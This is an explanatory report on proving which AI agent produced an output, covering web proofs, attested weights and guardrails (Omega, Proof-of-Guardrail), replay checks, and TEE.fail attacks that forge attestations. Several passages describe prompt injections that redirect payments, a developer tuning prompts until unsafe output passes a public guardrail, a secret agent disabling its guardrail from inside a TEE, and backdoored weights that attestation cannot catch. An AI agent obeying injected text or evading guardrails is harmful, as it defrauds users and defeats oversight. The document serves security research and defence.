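The paper's main result is that web proofs typically take less than three times as long as direct calls. This holds for the first message, but by the 32nd, four of the five models exceeded that ratio. The agent resends the whole conversation with each request, so the notary has more to process each time. The slowdown is greatest for the fastest models, because they leave less waiting time in which to do the extra work.

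The figures for the 32nd message probably overstate the slowdown from web proofs a little, because they compare a request with a long conversation to a direct call with one short message. A direct call with the long conversation would presumably take longer too. Agents can also shorten their history by summarising older messages, as many already do.

A single notarised connection kept open for a whole conversation could handle only six messages. Using a new connection for each message, and preparing it while the model was still answering the previous one, cut the set-up time from about 9.8 seconds to 1.5 seconds and allowed conversations of 32 messages. Running the notary in a TEE added about 12% to the total time.

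A few extra seconds hardly matter for a payment or an investment decision, but they would for a coding agent that calls its model hundreds of times in an afternoon.

### VeriTrade

To test VET on a realistic task, Grigor and colleagues built a trading agent called VeriTrade. It gets prices from the cryptocurrency data service CoinGecko and market sentiment from the prediction market Polymarket. Claude Haiku 4.5 then decides what to trade, and the agent places the order on the decentralised cryptocurrency exchange CoW Swap.

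The market data is public, so VeriTrade fetches it through a TEE proxy. Requests to Claude contain an API key and possibly a private prompt, so VeriTrade uses web proofs for them. A trading decision took an average of 5.8 seconds over 20 runs with web proofs, and 4.2 seconds with a TEE proxy.

The host submits a trace with each decision. An investor who suspects the operator of buying a token for its own benefit can use the trace to check which prices the agent received and what Claude replied. If the notary is honest, the operator can't have written that reply.

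But unlike TEE_HEE's design, the trace doesn't lock the wallet. Anyone who holds the wallet's key can make other trades, and the investor has to notice that those trades lack a valid trace.

### Authentic outputs that the host has chosen

Grigor and colleagues say that VET provides host-independent authentication but not host-independent autonomy. Autonomy also requires that the host cannot significantly influence the agent's decisions by covert means, such as timing or suppression. A host can still delay VET's outputs, withhold them or choose which ones to show.

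Choosing which run to publish is useful to a dishonest operator because a model can give different answers to the same question. Suppose the operator owns a token that Claude would recommend buying in one run out of ten. If the operator runs the agent 20 times, the chance of at least one such recommendation is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. The operator can publish that run and discard the rest. The published trace is authentic, so the operator can truthfully say that nobody altered the agent's advice.

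The operator could also present an old recommendation as a new one, because VET doesn't yet prove when a run took place. Grigor and colleagues suggest adding trusted timestamps or random numbers from a public source. A random number included in the request would show that the run hadn't started before the number became public. But neither method would reveal that the operator had made 20 runs in the same minute.

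Numbering the runs would help reveal any that the operator left out. *HANSARD* (2026), a design for investigating systems made of many agents, puts independent witnesses at five points, including model calls and tool calls. Each witness keeps its signing key in a TEE and numbers its entries in sequence. If the operator published only run 14 out of 20, readers could tell from the missing numbers that there had been other runs. But a run on a channel without a witness would leave no gap in the numbering.

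Such evidence is easier to use against an operator than in its defence. As Zhao explains, a single authenticated action can contradict a claim that an agent kept within its permissions, provided the record of those permissions is complete. To support the claim, the operator needs independent records that would have shown any violation. For example, one VET trace could prove that VeriTrade broke a trading limit, but the operator couldn't prove that it never did just by producing many traces of proper trades.

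### Proving a configuration instead of a key

With a long-lived key, a relying party learns that someone used a particular secret. With VET, it learns that a particular kind of agent produced an output. This changes what happens in several common situations:

| Situation | Long-lived key | VET |
|---|---|---|
| A thief copies the agent's secrets | The thief can sign anything in the agent's name | The thief can run the declared agent, but can't pass off their own text as its output |
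| The operator replaces the model | Signatures look the same as before | The output no longer matches the AID |
| The agent moves to another host | Someone must move the key or register a new one | The identifier stays the same |
| Somebody else runs an identical agent | The copy has its own key | The copy has the same identifier |
| The operator withholds an output | The signature doesn't reveal it | The proof doesn't reveal it |

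The fourth row describes a real weakness. The AID doesn't identify the operator's account with the model provider, so anyone with their own account could run the same agent and get outputs that pass every check. An investor could tell that an agent matching VeriTrade's description had recommended a trade, but not whether it was the copy managing their money.

The identifier may also be short-lived. VeriTrade's AID names a dated version of Claude Haiku 4.5. When Anthropic retires that version, the operator will need a new AID and will have to persuade investors that the new agent is the old one's successor.

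In the dispute over 8,400 euros, VET could supply the material the agent had read, which Ganesan's records lack. The operator could reveal the notarised session in which the agent fetched the email with the false bank details, followed by the model's reply with the same account number. This would be good evidence that the operator's staff hadn't typed in the number. It wouldn't show who had sent the email, and an order caused by a prompt injection is as authentic as any other.

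The bank would also have to see the operator's instructions to the model, because a hidden prompt could have told the model to pay that account. Web proofs let an operator keep its prompts private, but an operator that wants to clear itself may have to give up this privacy.

An obvious improvement is to combine the two approaches by giving a particular copy of an agent a key that it can use only while running the declared code. 0G, a company that makes blockchain infrastructure for AI, is testing a similar product. It says that each agent's key stays inside an attested TEE, where even the agent's owner can't see it, and that the agent signs every response. This would avoid TEE_HEE's reliance on a password, but a host could still withhold responses.

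Suzuki (2026), in *Internalising the Identity Primitive*, ties the key to the model even more closely by calculating the model's weights from the agent's private key. A public blockchain then checks a proof of this connection every time the agent acts, and rejects an agent with substituted weights. Suzuki ran such an agent, with only 416 weights, for 2.36 days on a test network. Weights calculated from a key are effectively random, so the method wouldn't work for a language model, which learns its weights from data. Suzuki also acknowledges that the machine's operator could still halt or seize the agent.

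VET relies on the provider to run the model that was requested. A web proof can show that a reply came from Anthropic's server and that the request named Claude Haiku 4.5, but not which weights produced the reply. If Anthropic had switched to a cheaper model, the operator could truthfully deny making the switch, and the investor would have no evidence of it. Proving which weights were running requires measuring them where they run, as Omega and Proof-of-Guardrail try to do.

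## Omega and Proof-of-Guardrail: attesting the weights and the scaffolding

Omega, a research system from December 2025, measures a model's weights on the machine that runs them, which VET's web proofs do not do. It also measures the agent's code and the user's request. Proof-of-Guardrail, from March 2026, measures only a safety check around the agent, so the developer can keep the agent secret.

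### Omega's chain of measurements

Bodea, Misono and colleagues designed Omega for agents that run on rented machines (*Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud*, 2025). They assume an attacker controls the data centre's software, including the hypervisor, the program that divides one physical computer into many virtual ones. Omega therefore runs in a confidential virtual machine, whose memory the hypervisor can't read. Early TEEs had little memory and needed specially written software. Confidential virtual machines, a newer kind of TEE, can run ordinary programs, as MIRI's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* explains.

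On its own, such a machine has two weaknesses as a home for agents. It protects the processor's memory but not the graphics processor (GPU), where the model does most of its work. It also gives all the code inside it the same privileges, so a compromised agent could interfere with the program that takes the measurements. Omega addresses the first by using an NVIDIA H100, a GPU with its own protected mode and its own attestation. For the second, it divides the virtual machine into three levels:

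| Privilege | What runs there | Its job |
|---|---|---|
| Highest | The trusted monitor | Keeps the measurements and controls which memory the other levels can reach |
| Middle | The platform and the orchestrator | Run the GPU, storage and log, start agents and check their requests against a policy |
| Lowest | The agents and the model | Do the work, with no network access of their own |

The evidence starts with the hardware and works upwards:

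1. The processor measures the trusted monitor before the virtual machine starts.
2. The monitor measures the firmware and the platform software as they load and compares them with the values it expects. If either is different, the machine stops starting up.
3. The platform checks the GPU's attestation and opens an encrypted channel to it.
4. A user sends a random number. The processor signs a report containing the monitor's measurement, the random number, a hash of the GPU's attestation and a hash of a fresh public key.
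5. The user checks all this and uses the public key to set up an encrypted connection.

After that, the user knows that their requests go to a machine running this software, but not yet which agent or model will handle them.

### Why Omega measures the weights only once

When somebody first uses an agent, Omega fetches its code, model, policy and any adapters (small sets of extra weights that adjust a model for a particular job). It hashes each one and keeps the hashes in protected memory. After each task, it hashes only the user's request, the user's policy and the result, then combines these new hashes with the stored ones in a single report. Bodea and colleagues call this differential attestation.

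The reason for it is speed:

| What Omega attests | Time | How often |
|---|---|---|
| The platform, including the GPU | 8.3 s | Once for each user |
| The model | 15.6 s | When it first loads |
| The agent | 1.6 s | When it first runs |
| The request and result | About 0.2 s | For every task |

Attesting everything from scratch would add nearly 26 seconds to each task. But an old hash of the weights is good evidence only if nothing could have changed the weights since. Omega relies on its internal barriers to prevent such changes, and the prototype doesn't have all of them yet. Bodea and colleagues ran their tests without the three privilege levels or the measured start-up. They estimated from a separate test that the privilege levels would add at most 0.03% to the running time. That estimate is plausible, but nobody has tested whether a hostile agent could get past the finished barriers.

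The Omega paper uses Tamarin, a program for checking security protocols, to prove that if a user accepts a report, a genuine Omega machine computed the result using the components the user asked for. The proof assumes that the hardware's attestations are sound, which TEE.fail and later attacks put in doubt.

Omega starts an agent 181 times faster than a system that gives every agent its own confidential virtual machine, because it puts many agents in one. It also needs about a tenth of the memory, and each turn of an agent's work takes 5 to 20% less time. A turn takes on average 7% longer than with ordinary, unprotected virtual machines and 36% longer than with unprotected containers, the lightweight packages that most cloud software runs in. The paper's introduction says that Omega "matches the performance of non-confidential deployments", which is fair for virtual machines but not for containers.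 The turn times also exclude the time spent on measuring.

In the dispute over 8,400 euros, Omega would help the data centre most. Omega's report would tie the bookkeeper's request to a particular model, agent and result, and would come with a log of the agent's tool calls, including the one with the account number. If the hardware had not been compromised, the data centre's staff could not have written that call.

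The operator would be in a weaker position. As with any attestation, the hash of its code clears the operator only if somebody has read that code. An operator could publish its code and prompts, but many operators regard them as trade secrets.

### A public wrapper around a secret agent

In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) consider a developer who advertises a guardrail (a program that checks an agent's actions or replies and blocks bad ones) but may not actually run it. The developer wants to prove that the guardrail ran while keeping the agent secret.

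Their solution is to put the guardrail in a public program, the wrapper, through which everything going into or out of the agent has to pass. Call the wrapper f, the user's message x, the secret agent s and the response r. Then

r = f(x, s)

The developer loads the wrapper into a TEE, and the hardware records its measurement, m. Only afterwards does the wrapper load the agent, as a piece of secret input, so m doesn't depend on the agent at all. When the wrapper has a response, it computes

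d = Hash(x, r)

and the TEE signs an attestation containing m and d. The user hashes the published wrapper and compares the result with m, hashes the message and response and compares the result with d, and checks the signature. If all three checks succeed, this response to this message came out of the published wrapper.

Jin and colleagues built the system for OpenClaw, an open-source agent, on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves. To test it, they changed a line of the guardrail's code in 10 trials, a random byte of the attestation in 100 and the response in another 100. Verification failed every time. This is reassuring about the implementation, though hashes and signatures are designed to catch exactly these changes.

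The protection made everything slower by a quarter to a third or so:

| Task | Ordinary server | In the TEE | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content check with Llama Guard 3 | 0.42 s | 0.55 s | 29.7% |
| Writing a response (first set of messages) | 2.05 s | 2.83 s | 38.0% |
| Fact check with Loki | 15.96 s | 20.41 s | 27.8% |
| Writing a response (second set) | 1.93 s | 2.41 s | 24.8% |

Making the attestation took another tenth of a second. The 38% is a rough figure, because response times in the TEE varied widely.

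Cost could be a greater obstacle for small developers. A server that can run OpenClaw costs $0.0104 an hour, but the enclave needs one with much more memory, which costs $0.192 an hour. That is 18.5 times as much, or roughly $140 a month instead of $8. Somebody running a free chatbot would notice the difference far more than a business that handles other people's payments.

The proof has two limits. Amazon runs the machine and vouches for the measurement, so the attestation can clear the developer but not Amazon. In these experiments, the agent's model, GPT-5.1, and Llama Guard also ran outside the TEE, and the wrapper reached both over the internet. The attestation therefore covers the code that requested a verdict from Llama Guard and acted on it, but not the weights that produced the verdict. Users have to decide whether to trust the two model services, as they did with TEE_HEE and OpenRouter.

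### Why a guardrail that ran may not have helped

Jin and colleagues warn that nobody should interpret or advertise their proof as proof of safety. A response can have a valid proof and still be unsafe, because the guardrail can miss unsafe content. In their tests, Llama Guard 3 caught only 54% of the unsafe content, and 41% of what it flagged was harmless. Loki, which looks up claims on the web, caught 81% of false statements but also rejected 39% of true ones.

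Those error rates apply when nobody is trying to fool the guardrail. A dishonest developer can fool it much more often, because the guardrail has to be public for anyone to check its measurement. The developer can run a private copy and rewrite the agent's prompts until bad responses get through. The paper's example is a financial news agent that gives misleading advice after its developer finds a way past the guardrail. Each piece of advice would come with a genuine proof, which might make it more persuasive.

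The agent, whose code is secret, could also attack the wrapper from inside the TEE. If it can run commands there, it may be able to switch off the guardrail without changing the measurement taken at loading. Jin and colleagues suggest letting developers supply only prompts and no executable code. They also want researchers to agree on which guardrails are good enough, since most users can't judge this from source code.

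The method seems better suited to simple rules than to guardrails that are themselves language models. Suppose the bookkeeper's operator had used a wrapper that refused any payment to an account outside a fixed list. The bank could verify that the wrapper had handled the order. The rule would have no error rate and no wording could change its result, although somebody would still have to put the right accounts on the list.

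### Measuring weights that the owner keeps secret

Bodea and colleagues tested Omega with models whose weights anyone can download. Anthropic and OpenAI don't release the weights of their leading models, so the companies would have to supply the attestation for those models themselves.

*Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs (now Irregular), sketches how a company could run such a service. The design aims to spare the model owner, the user and the cloud provider from having to trust one another with their secrets. The owner sends encrypted weights to the cloud, and the user sends encrypted prompts. A key service releases the decryption keys only to a TEE whose attestation shows that it is running the approved program, so the weights and prompts are readable only inside the TEE.

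Models run on GPUs or similar chips, so the protected area has to include those chips. The whitepaper describes two ways to do this. The chip can have its own protected mode, as the H100 does, or the designer can attach an ordinary chip to a TEE on the main processor. For models with dangerous capabilities, the owner might even keep the weights inside the protected area from the start of training, so that its own staff can't read them directly.

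The main purpose is secrecy. Pattern Labs and Anthropic treat a user's ability to verify the program as beneficial but optional, and note that without it the user has to trust the model's owner. For the VeriTrade investor, this verification would matter most. The owner could publish a hash of the weights without revealing them, and the TEE could include that hash in its reports. The investor wouldn't learn what the weights do, but would know if Anthropic had replaced them.

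*OpenPcc* (2026) mentions similar systems built by Google, Anthropic and Apple, and describes Google's assurances as difficult to verify. If outsiders can't check an attestation, it gives the investor about as much assurance as a promise from the company would.

Where no suitable hardware is available, Zhou (2026), in *Governing Dynamic Capabilities*, proposes to check the model by replaying its work. A verifier runs the declared model on the recorded input, with the same settings, and compares the output with the original. If n randomly chosen outputs all pass, then with confidence 1 − α, the share of outputs that would fail is at most

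ε = 1 − α^(1/n)

If a share ε of outputs were bad, the chance of drawing n good ones in a row would be (1 − ε)ⁿ. The formula gives the ε at which this chance equals α. With 99% confidence, up to about 9% of outputs could still be bad after 50 passes, and up to 2.3% after 200. This is useful against a provider that swaps in a cheaper model for everybody. It is much less useful against an operator that substitutes a single reply, because a sample of 200 would probably miss one false payment order in a thousand.

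Replay also requires a model that gives nearly the same answer twice. In Zhou's tests, the average character-by-character match between two runs ranged from 98.7% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 16.9% for Kimi K2.5. Zhou sets the pass mark for prose at 10%. But outputs from different providers' models matched by 11.4% on average, which is above the pass mark, although the paper calls it "well below." A substituted model could therefore often pass. Zhou combines four measures of similarity to reduce the problem.

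If the provider itself is the suspect, a more basic difficulty for the verifier is getting a trustworthy copy of the declared model. If Anthropic had secretly switched models, replaying the request through its service would run the replacement again, and the outputs would match.

Zhou also shows that an unverifiable agent in a chain undermines the evidence for every agent after it. Suppose one agent reads the invoice and passes the account number to a second agent, which makes the payment. A perfect record of the second agent would show only that it had paid the account it was given.

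### Known weights and unknown behaviour

Even a perfect measurement establishes only which weights ran. A model with goals its developers never intended can be hashed and attested like any other. The hash may help an investigator, who can examine the same weights later, but it doesn't show that the model was honest when it chose the account number.

Omega's security analysis lists attestation as its defence against model providers whose models contain backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a particular input triggers. Attestation stops anyone from replacing a clean model with a tampered copy, but it doesn't detect a backdoor that the provider built into the original, because the backdoored weights are then the expected ones. Bodea and colleagues in effect set this problem aside by assuming that a component behaves as its measurement indicates once Omega has validated it.

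At best, a measurement lets relying parties use someone else's judgement of a model. If an independent laboratory examined a model and published its hash, they could confirm that an agent was using that model. But METR, which evaluates AI models, agreed in its October 2026 review of Anthropic's risk report that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low mainly because the models had limited capabilities, rather than because of alignment training or safeguards.

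The same weights can also behave differently from one run to the next. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, conclude that a credential verifying what an agent is "cannot guarantee what it will *do*". They distinguish the identity of a model, meaning its weights, from that of an agent, which also has a system prompt (its standing instructions), tools and credentials, and they treat a particular running copy as a third thing. This distinction helps explain why a bank learns so little from an attestation of the model alone, since a careful bookkeeping agent and a fraudulent one can share every weight and differ only in a few lines of instructions.

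### Text and tools that arrive after the measurement

An attested agent keeps reading, and nothing in the measurement distinguishes a supplier's real email from a criminal's. Nguyen and Husain (2026), in *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, put a number on this. ATI is a system for agents that work across organisations, and one of its checks compares an agent's model, tools and system prompt with approved versions. Nguyen and Husain ran 14 kinds of attack against five models in a simulation and turned on the defences one at a time:

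| Attack | Stopped before the check | Stopped with the check |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody replaces the model | 0% | 100% |
| Somebody edits the system prompt | 27% | 100% |
| Somebody replaces a tool with a poisoned one | 81% | 100% |
| The agent reads a prompt injection | 52% | 52% |

The first row is the best argument for attestation, because the replacement model, GPT-3.5-Turbo, did the job it was given and nothing in its behaviour revealed the switch. In the last row, any resistance to the injection came from the models themselves. Two of them never resisted it, and another resisted it in 93% of trials.

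Omega does better against injections because its orchestrator checks each tool call against a policy on which tools, files and recipients the agent may use. Its measurements don't provide this protection. Bodea and colleagues tried five groups of attacks on an agent using the open model GPT OSS 120B. About 98% of the attacks succeeded without a policy, and none succeeded with one. However, they wrote a suitable policy for each attack, and a real user wouldn't know which attack to expect.

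One of their attacks is close to the bookkeeper's case. The user asks the agent to send a seller $125, and hidden text tells it to add 1,000. No fixed rule could tell the right amount from the wrong one, so the policy asked the user to confirm the transfer. The attack failed only on the assumption that the user would notice the wrong amount. The policies also only partly restored the agent's usefulness. The agent made the correct tool call for 99% of requests in normal conditions, 71% after the injection and 81% with the policy switched on.

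Attestation adds evidence that a particular policy was in force. If Omega's report includes a rule requiring confirmation of every transfer, the operator can show that it didn't leave the rule out. If the rule is missing, the bookkeeper can use the report to show that the operator left it out.

An agent can also gain new abilities after the measurement. In Zhou's example, an agent certified to write and test code picks up a web browser from a plugin marketplace. Its program and key haven't changed, so its credentials are still valid. The same would be true of an agent in a TEE. Zhou makes this objection to *Binding Agent ID*, which proves what program an agent runs but doesn't cover the tools it finds later.

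Zhou's remedy is to put a hash of the complete list of tools in the agent's certificate. The list gives each tool's name, version, permissions and a hash of its code. Whenever the agent asks for access to something, the verifier hashes the current list and compares

Hash( tools now ) = Hash( tools in the certificate )

If a tool has been added, removed or changed, the two hashes differ, and the agent gets no access until a person or organisation approves the new list. New conversations and memories don't affect the hash, so they don't interrupt the agent's work. An agent that can suddenly browse the web or send money should probably need new approval, though people who want agents to find their own tools will dislike the interruptions.

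The hash is weaker for tools that run on someone else's servers. Their code is usually secret, so the list contains only a hash of the public description. If a company changed how its payment tool handled account numbers but left the description the same, the check would still pass.

Zhou's objection applies less strongly to Omega. Omega's policies forbid any tool they don't mention, so the agent couldn't use a newly discovered browser, and the report includes the policy. A policy that allowed every tool from a certain server would bring the problem back.

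### Who takes the measurement

Nguyen and Husain's figures of 100% come from a simulation in which one program ran all the organisations, the agents and the checks. They didn't sign the check results, explaining that a signature "would add nothing here" because no separate, untrusted party makes the measurement. The same process produced and read each result, so anyone who had taken it over could have signed a false result as easily as a true one.

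Signatures become useful once the measurement has to be sent to another organisation. In the software package Nguyen and Husain released, the machine running the calling agent signs a report of the agent's model, tools and prompt, and the organisation receiving the request compares it with the approved versions. The receiver can then show a third party what the caller's side reported. But the caller's own machine writes the report, and Nguyen and Husain acknowledge that their system can't detect a false report from a compromised host. If the bookkeeper suspected the operator of running an altered agent, the operator's signed report would be weak evidence to the contrary.

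ATI's records of what agents did have the same weakness. Nguyen and Husain claim non-repudiation for logged actions only as long as nobody has stolen the signing key, but each organisation holds the key to its own log and could rewrite the entries. It could also delete the most recent ones, because nothing records how long the log should be. Keeping the key with an independent service, as Keita and Homan propose, would help with both problems.

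*The Prove-Transform-Verify (PTV) Protocol for Attested Agent Identity* (Damodaran, 2026), an individual proposal to the IETF from April 2026, uses a security chip to support an agent's report of what it is running. The agent can prove that it is running an approved model and policy without revealing either. The relying party sends a random number, and the agent answers with either evidence tied to a key in the chip or a zero-knowledge proof, for example that the hash of its configuration matches the one on file. A hospital could use this to check that a diagnosis came from an approved system without seeing patients' records.

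The draft's first stage proves a statement about a configuration's hash. This shows that an approved configuration exists on the agent's side, but the relying party has to assume that the output came from it. The proof therefore doesn't support the draft's description of this stage as proving that a task "was executed correctly on an authorized model". The proof took about 187 milliseconds in the prototype, far less than a zero-knowledge proof of a language model's computation would need.

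Damodaran acknowledges that, after enrolment, PTV doesn't detect a prompt injection, a change in behaviour after the agent has condensed its memory, or even replacement of the weights. If any of these has changed the agent's behaviour, a valid attestation is a "false signal" that it is still the agent the relying party approved. Damodaran recommends asking for a new attestation at each important decision. This prevents an agent from reusing an old attestation, but a hijacked agent can still supply a new one.

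## TEE.fail: attestation keys taken from fully updated machines

TEE_HEE, Omega and the highest assurance level of the Agent Authenticator all assume that only a genuine protected machine can sign an attestation. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published TEE.fail, an attack that extracts the attestation key from such a machine. Anyone with that key can sign an attestation for an agent that never ran.

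### What the attack needs and what it yields

The attacker needs physical access to the server and control of its operating system. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) reports that the equipment costs less than $1,000. Earlier work had put the price at about $170,000, and companies that relied on TEEs had often argued that such attacks required an expensive laboratory. Ars Technica's *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* (2025) describes an attack that takes three minutes. In *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual puts the time at about fifteen minutes.

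The weakness is that current server TEEs from Intel and AMD produce the same encrypted output every time the same data is written to the same place in memory. Somebody who can watch the memory can therefore recognise repeated values without breaking the encryption, which can be enough to work out a secret key. Intel's older TEEs for personal computers didn't have this weakness, but they could protect only 512 megabytes of memory. Chuang and colleagues explain that Intel gave up the stronger encryption to protect up to a terabyte on servers.

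On Intel machines, the researchers extracted the key that a machine uses to certify its attestation keys. Intel certifies this key for each machine, so the researchers could create their own attestation keys with certificates that led back to Intel's root certificate. The machines had the status "UpToDate", the best that Intel's attestation system gives, so a relying party that required fully updated machines would have accepted the forged attestations.

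The researchers forged a TDX report with nonsensical measurements, and it passed verification at the "UpToDate" grade. They also ran a workload with no protection while passing off a genuine NVIDIA attestation of a different computer's GPU as their own.

The AMD result is narrower. On Zen 5 servers, the researchers recovered a signing key that ordinary cryptographic software was using inside a confidential virtual machine, not the key that signs AMD's attestations. For an agent, this could be just as damaging, because the key in memory might be the one the agent uses to sign its payment orders.

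### The systems they tested

| System | What it does | What the researchers showed |
|---|---|---|
| BuilderNet | Assembles blocks of transactions for the Ethereum blockchain | A malicious operator could read configuration secrets and trade ahead of users without detection |
| Dstack | Runs ordinary applications inside TDX | Two applications, one of them a front end for a language model, passed attestation while running unprotected |
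| Secret Network | Runs blockchain programs on private data | The key of a single node gave access to the master key for the whole network |

Flashbots, which helps develop BuilderNet, points out that the researchers attacked a non-production copy in a laboratory. The test shows what a dishonest operator with physical access to the machine could do, not that anyone has stolen from BuilderNet's users. For Secret Network, the researchers took the node's key directly from protected memory, without needing to forge an attestation.

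TEE_HEE also used Dstack on TDX. It went live a year before TEE.fail appeared, and there is no sign that anyone attacked it this way. But a reader who looks back at its attestation now must also assume that nobody with access to the server had taken its keys, which few people would have thought to state in 2024.

In a trial on a test network, a forged report also passed the verification software of Automata, which checks attestations on public blockchains. ElizaOS, a framework for building AI agents, is among the projects that rely on Automata. Some of these projects make further checks before they let a machine in, but a project that accepts any machine with a valid attestation has no other defence against a forged one.

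### WireTap and Battering RAM

Researchers published two related attacks a few weeks before TEE.fail. Both worked on older servers with DDR4 memory, whereas TEE.fail works on newer DDR5 memory. WireTap, one of the two, took an attestation key from SGX, Intel's older kind of TEE, in under 45 minutes and for less than $1,000. WireTap's researchers used a forged attestation to join Secret Network's test network and obtain the secret that protects its data.

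KU Leuven, whose researchers built Battering RAM, says the attack needs a module that costs less than 50 euros. The WireTap researchers say their attack mainly breaches confidentiality, while Battering RAM mainly breaches integrity (quoted in The Hacker News, 2025). A breach of integrity is a separate problem for attribution, because if an attacker can alter a protected program's memory, a genuine attestation may describe code that was working on data the attacker had changed.

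The Battering RAM team had already found the BadRAM weakness in 2024, and manufacturers responded with firmware defences. TU Graz's *Past the Perimeter* (2026), the abstract of a talk on the two attacks, reports that Battering RAM defeats those defences. The Foreshadow attack of 2018 and the SGAxe attack of 2020 had also extracted attestation keys from SGX through software, but Intel could respond to those attacks with updates.

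### What the bank could no longer exclude

In the dispute over 8,400 euros, the data centre wanted to use an attestation to clear its staff. But a forger with a stolen Intel key could produce an attestation that passes every check the bank makes. The bank's random number wouldn't prevent this, because the forger could include it in a new report.

If the bank can't exclude a stolen key, its conclusions weaken as follows:

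| What the bank concluded from the attestation | What may have happened |
|---|---|
| The published runtime controls the signing key | Another program controls it, or a person at a keyboard |
| The private key has never left the TEE | The private key was never in a TEE |
| The approved model produced the order | A different model produced it, or no model did |
| A list of permitted payees was in force | The forger left the list out |
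| The agent's key has AL3 protection | The key is in an ordinary file |

The data centre could also forge an order without forging an attestation. If the operator's runtime really was in a TEE on the data centre's machine, somebody there could take the runtime's signing key from memory, as the researchers did with Secret Network's. The attestation would be genuine, and the false order's signature would verify against the public key the bank already had on file. The bank could not tell from its records that the order wasn't the agent's.

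The machine's owner is therefore a suspect again, because the attack requires physical access, control of the operating system and some undisturbed time with the server, and the owner has all three. An employee who can only log in remotely would need a different attack, such as the software attacks that researchers published later. But the bookkeeper wanted protection from the company that runs the machine, and a TEE can no longer provide that by itself.

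An operator who rents a server in somebody else's data centre can't easily open it. But the operator could buy a server, extract its attestation key, run an altered agent on any computer and send customers attestations for the published version. An outsider could do the same, but would still have to persuade the bank to accept a new public key as the agent's.

An investigator does have one good clue in the chip identifier on Intel's certificate for the stolen key, which the forger can't change without Intel's signature. If the bank kept the whole attestation, the identifier would lead to a particular machine, and so to the people who have had physical access to it, possibly including a previous owner who took the key before selling the server. But under Ganesan's design, the bank would have received only the assurance level, which doesn't identify the chip.

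Dates help less here than they did after the Nx theft. An attestation from before October 2025, when TEE.fail was published, is somewhat less likely to be false, but that date isn't a safe cut-off because a server's owner could have taken its key at any time since buying it. Intel can also revoke the certificate for a key it knows was stolen, but an owner who took the key from their own machine has no reason to report it.

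Like the credential thefts, the attack gives a guilty operator a better excuse, because the operator can now claim that the attested record was forged. Before TEE.fail, the operator would have had to claim that someone had broken a fully updated TDX machine, which nobody had publicly done. The excuse is still weak if the chip's identifier belongs to a machine that only the operator could reach.

Evidence that doesn't depend on the machine remains reliable. The forger couldn't produce the bookkeeper's passkey approval. A web proof from an independent notary would still show what the model provider had replied, unless people trusted the notary only because it ran in a TEE.

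### Attacks that the manufacturers exclude

Intel and AMD both replied on the day the researchers published. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) confirms that the research extends to its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon Scalable processors and to Xeon 6, but keeps such physical attacks out of scope, meaning Intel doesn't promise protection against them. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) also treats them as out of scope and says AMD plans no mitigations.

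The manufacturers have a reasonable case, because they designed server TEEs for guarded data centres and had excluded physical attacks before TEE.fail appeared. But as Chuang and colleagues note, many applications use TEEs to avoid trusting whoever operates the machine. A security specialist with three decades' experience told Ars Technica that physical access was "somehow out of scope when it's the entire point". The reporter also found more than a dozen organisations whose assurances about TEEs were confusing, misleading or false.

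For attribution, the manufacturer's exclusion of physical attacks matters more than the price of the equipment. A bank that treats an attestation as evidence against the machine's owner is relying on a protection the manufacturer never offered. The attestation can still be good evidence against people who couldn't have touched the server.

Flashbots' reply relies on this distinction. BuilderNet's operators must run their machines in approved clouds, and BuilderNet checks their internet addresses against a list as well as their attestations. Flashbots concludes that TEE.fail doesn't affect the live system and requires no changes to it. That seems right for BuilderNet's main concern, an operator who trades ahead of users, because an operator who rents a machine from a large cloud provider can't physically access the hardware. Requiring approved clouds gives no protection if the cloud provider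 cheats.

According to the engineer at Ritual, every network that published a response either already had its own controls on who could join or added them afterwards, so a valid attestation alone was not enough to join any of them.

### Proving where a machine is

An approved-cloud rule works only if somebody can check where a machine is, and an ordinary attestation doesn't show this. The engineer at Ritual gives the example of Google Cloud, which publishes the firmware for its confidential virtual machines. Anyone could run that firmware on a server in their basement and get a TDX attestation that looks the same as one from Google's data centre. When the engineer wrote, Google did not sign a statement of where these machines were, but it was reportedly working on one.

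Amazon and Microsoft do sign such statements for their own services. Proof-of-Guardrail benefits because only Amazon can sign attestations for its Nitro Enclaves, so a developer can't forge one with a key from a server bought elsewhere. Nitro doesn't protect against an Amazon insider with physical access.

Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues (2025), in *Proof of Cloud*, propose a way to check the location using a TPM, the kind of security chip that Ganesan's AL2 relies on:

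1. The cloud provider issues a certificate for the TPM in each of its servers, or for a software version of a TPM that it runs itself.
2. As the confidential virtual machine starts, the TPM and the TEE each record measurements of the software.
3. The relying party asks for signed reports from both.
4. It checks that the TPM's certificate comes from the cloud provider and that the measurements in the two reports match.

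On servers where the customer controls all the software, the TEE's report also contains a hash of a TPM-protected key, which makes it harder to combine reports from two machines. If the link to the TPM fails, the relying party has only an ordinary attestation.

*TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) does not use the TPM. The organisation that manages a server reads the chip's identifier from data that the manufacturer has signed, then issues its own certificate for that identifier. A relying party makes the usual attestation checks and also compares the identifier in the attestation with the one in the certificate. An attestation signed with a key stolen from another server fails this comparison because the key belongs to a different chip. In Sakurai's tests, the extra check took about 5 milliseconds.

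Intel has a similar scheme called Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE), in which a machine's owner, or somebody acting for the owner, signs a statement of who owns it. Intel has released tools for making and checking these statements. Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney acknowledge in *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (2026) that an endorsement is only as trustworthy as its signer. The relying party has to decide separately which signers to believe.

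| Scheme | Who confirms the location or ownership | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Rezabek and colleagues' design | The cloud provider | Assumes that the provider doesn't tamper with its own hardware |
| TEE Anchor | The organisation that manages the machine | Excludes attackers who can reach that organisation's machines |
| Intel's POE | The owner or its representative | Covers only Intel chips and has no direct way to revoke one endorsement |
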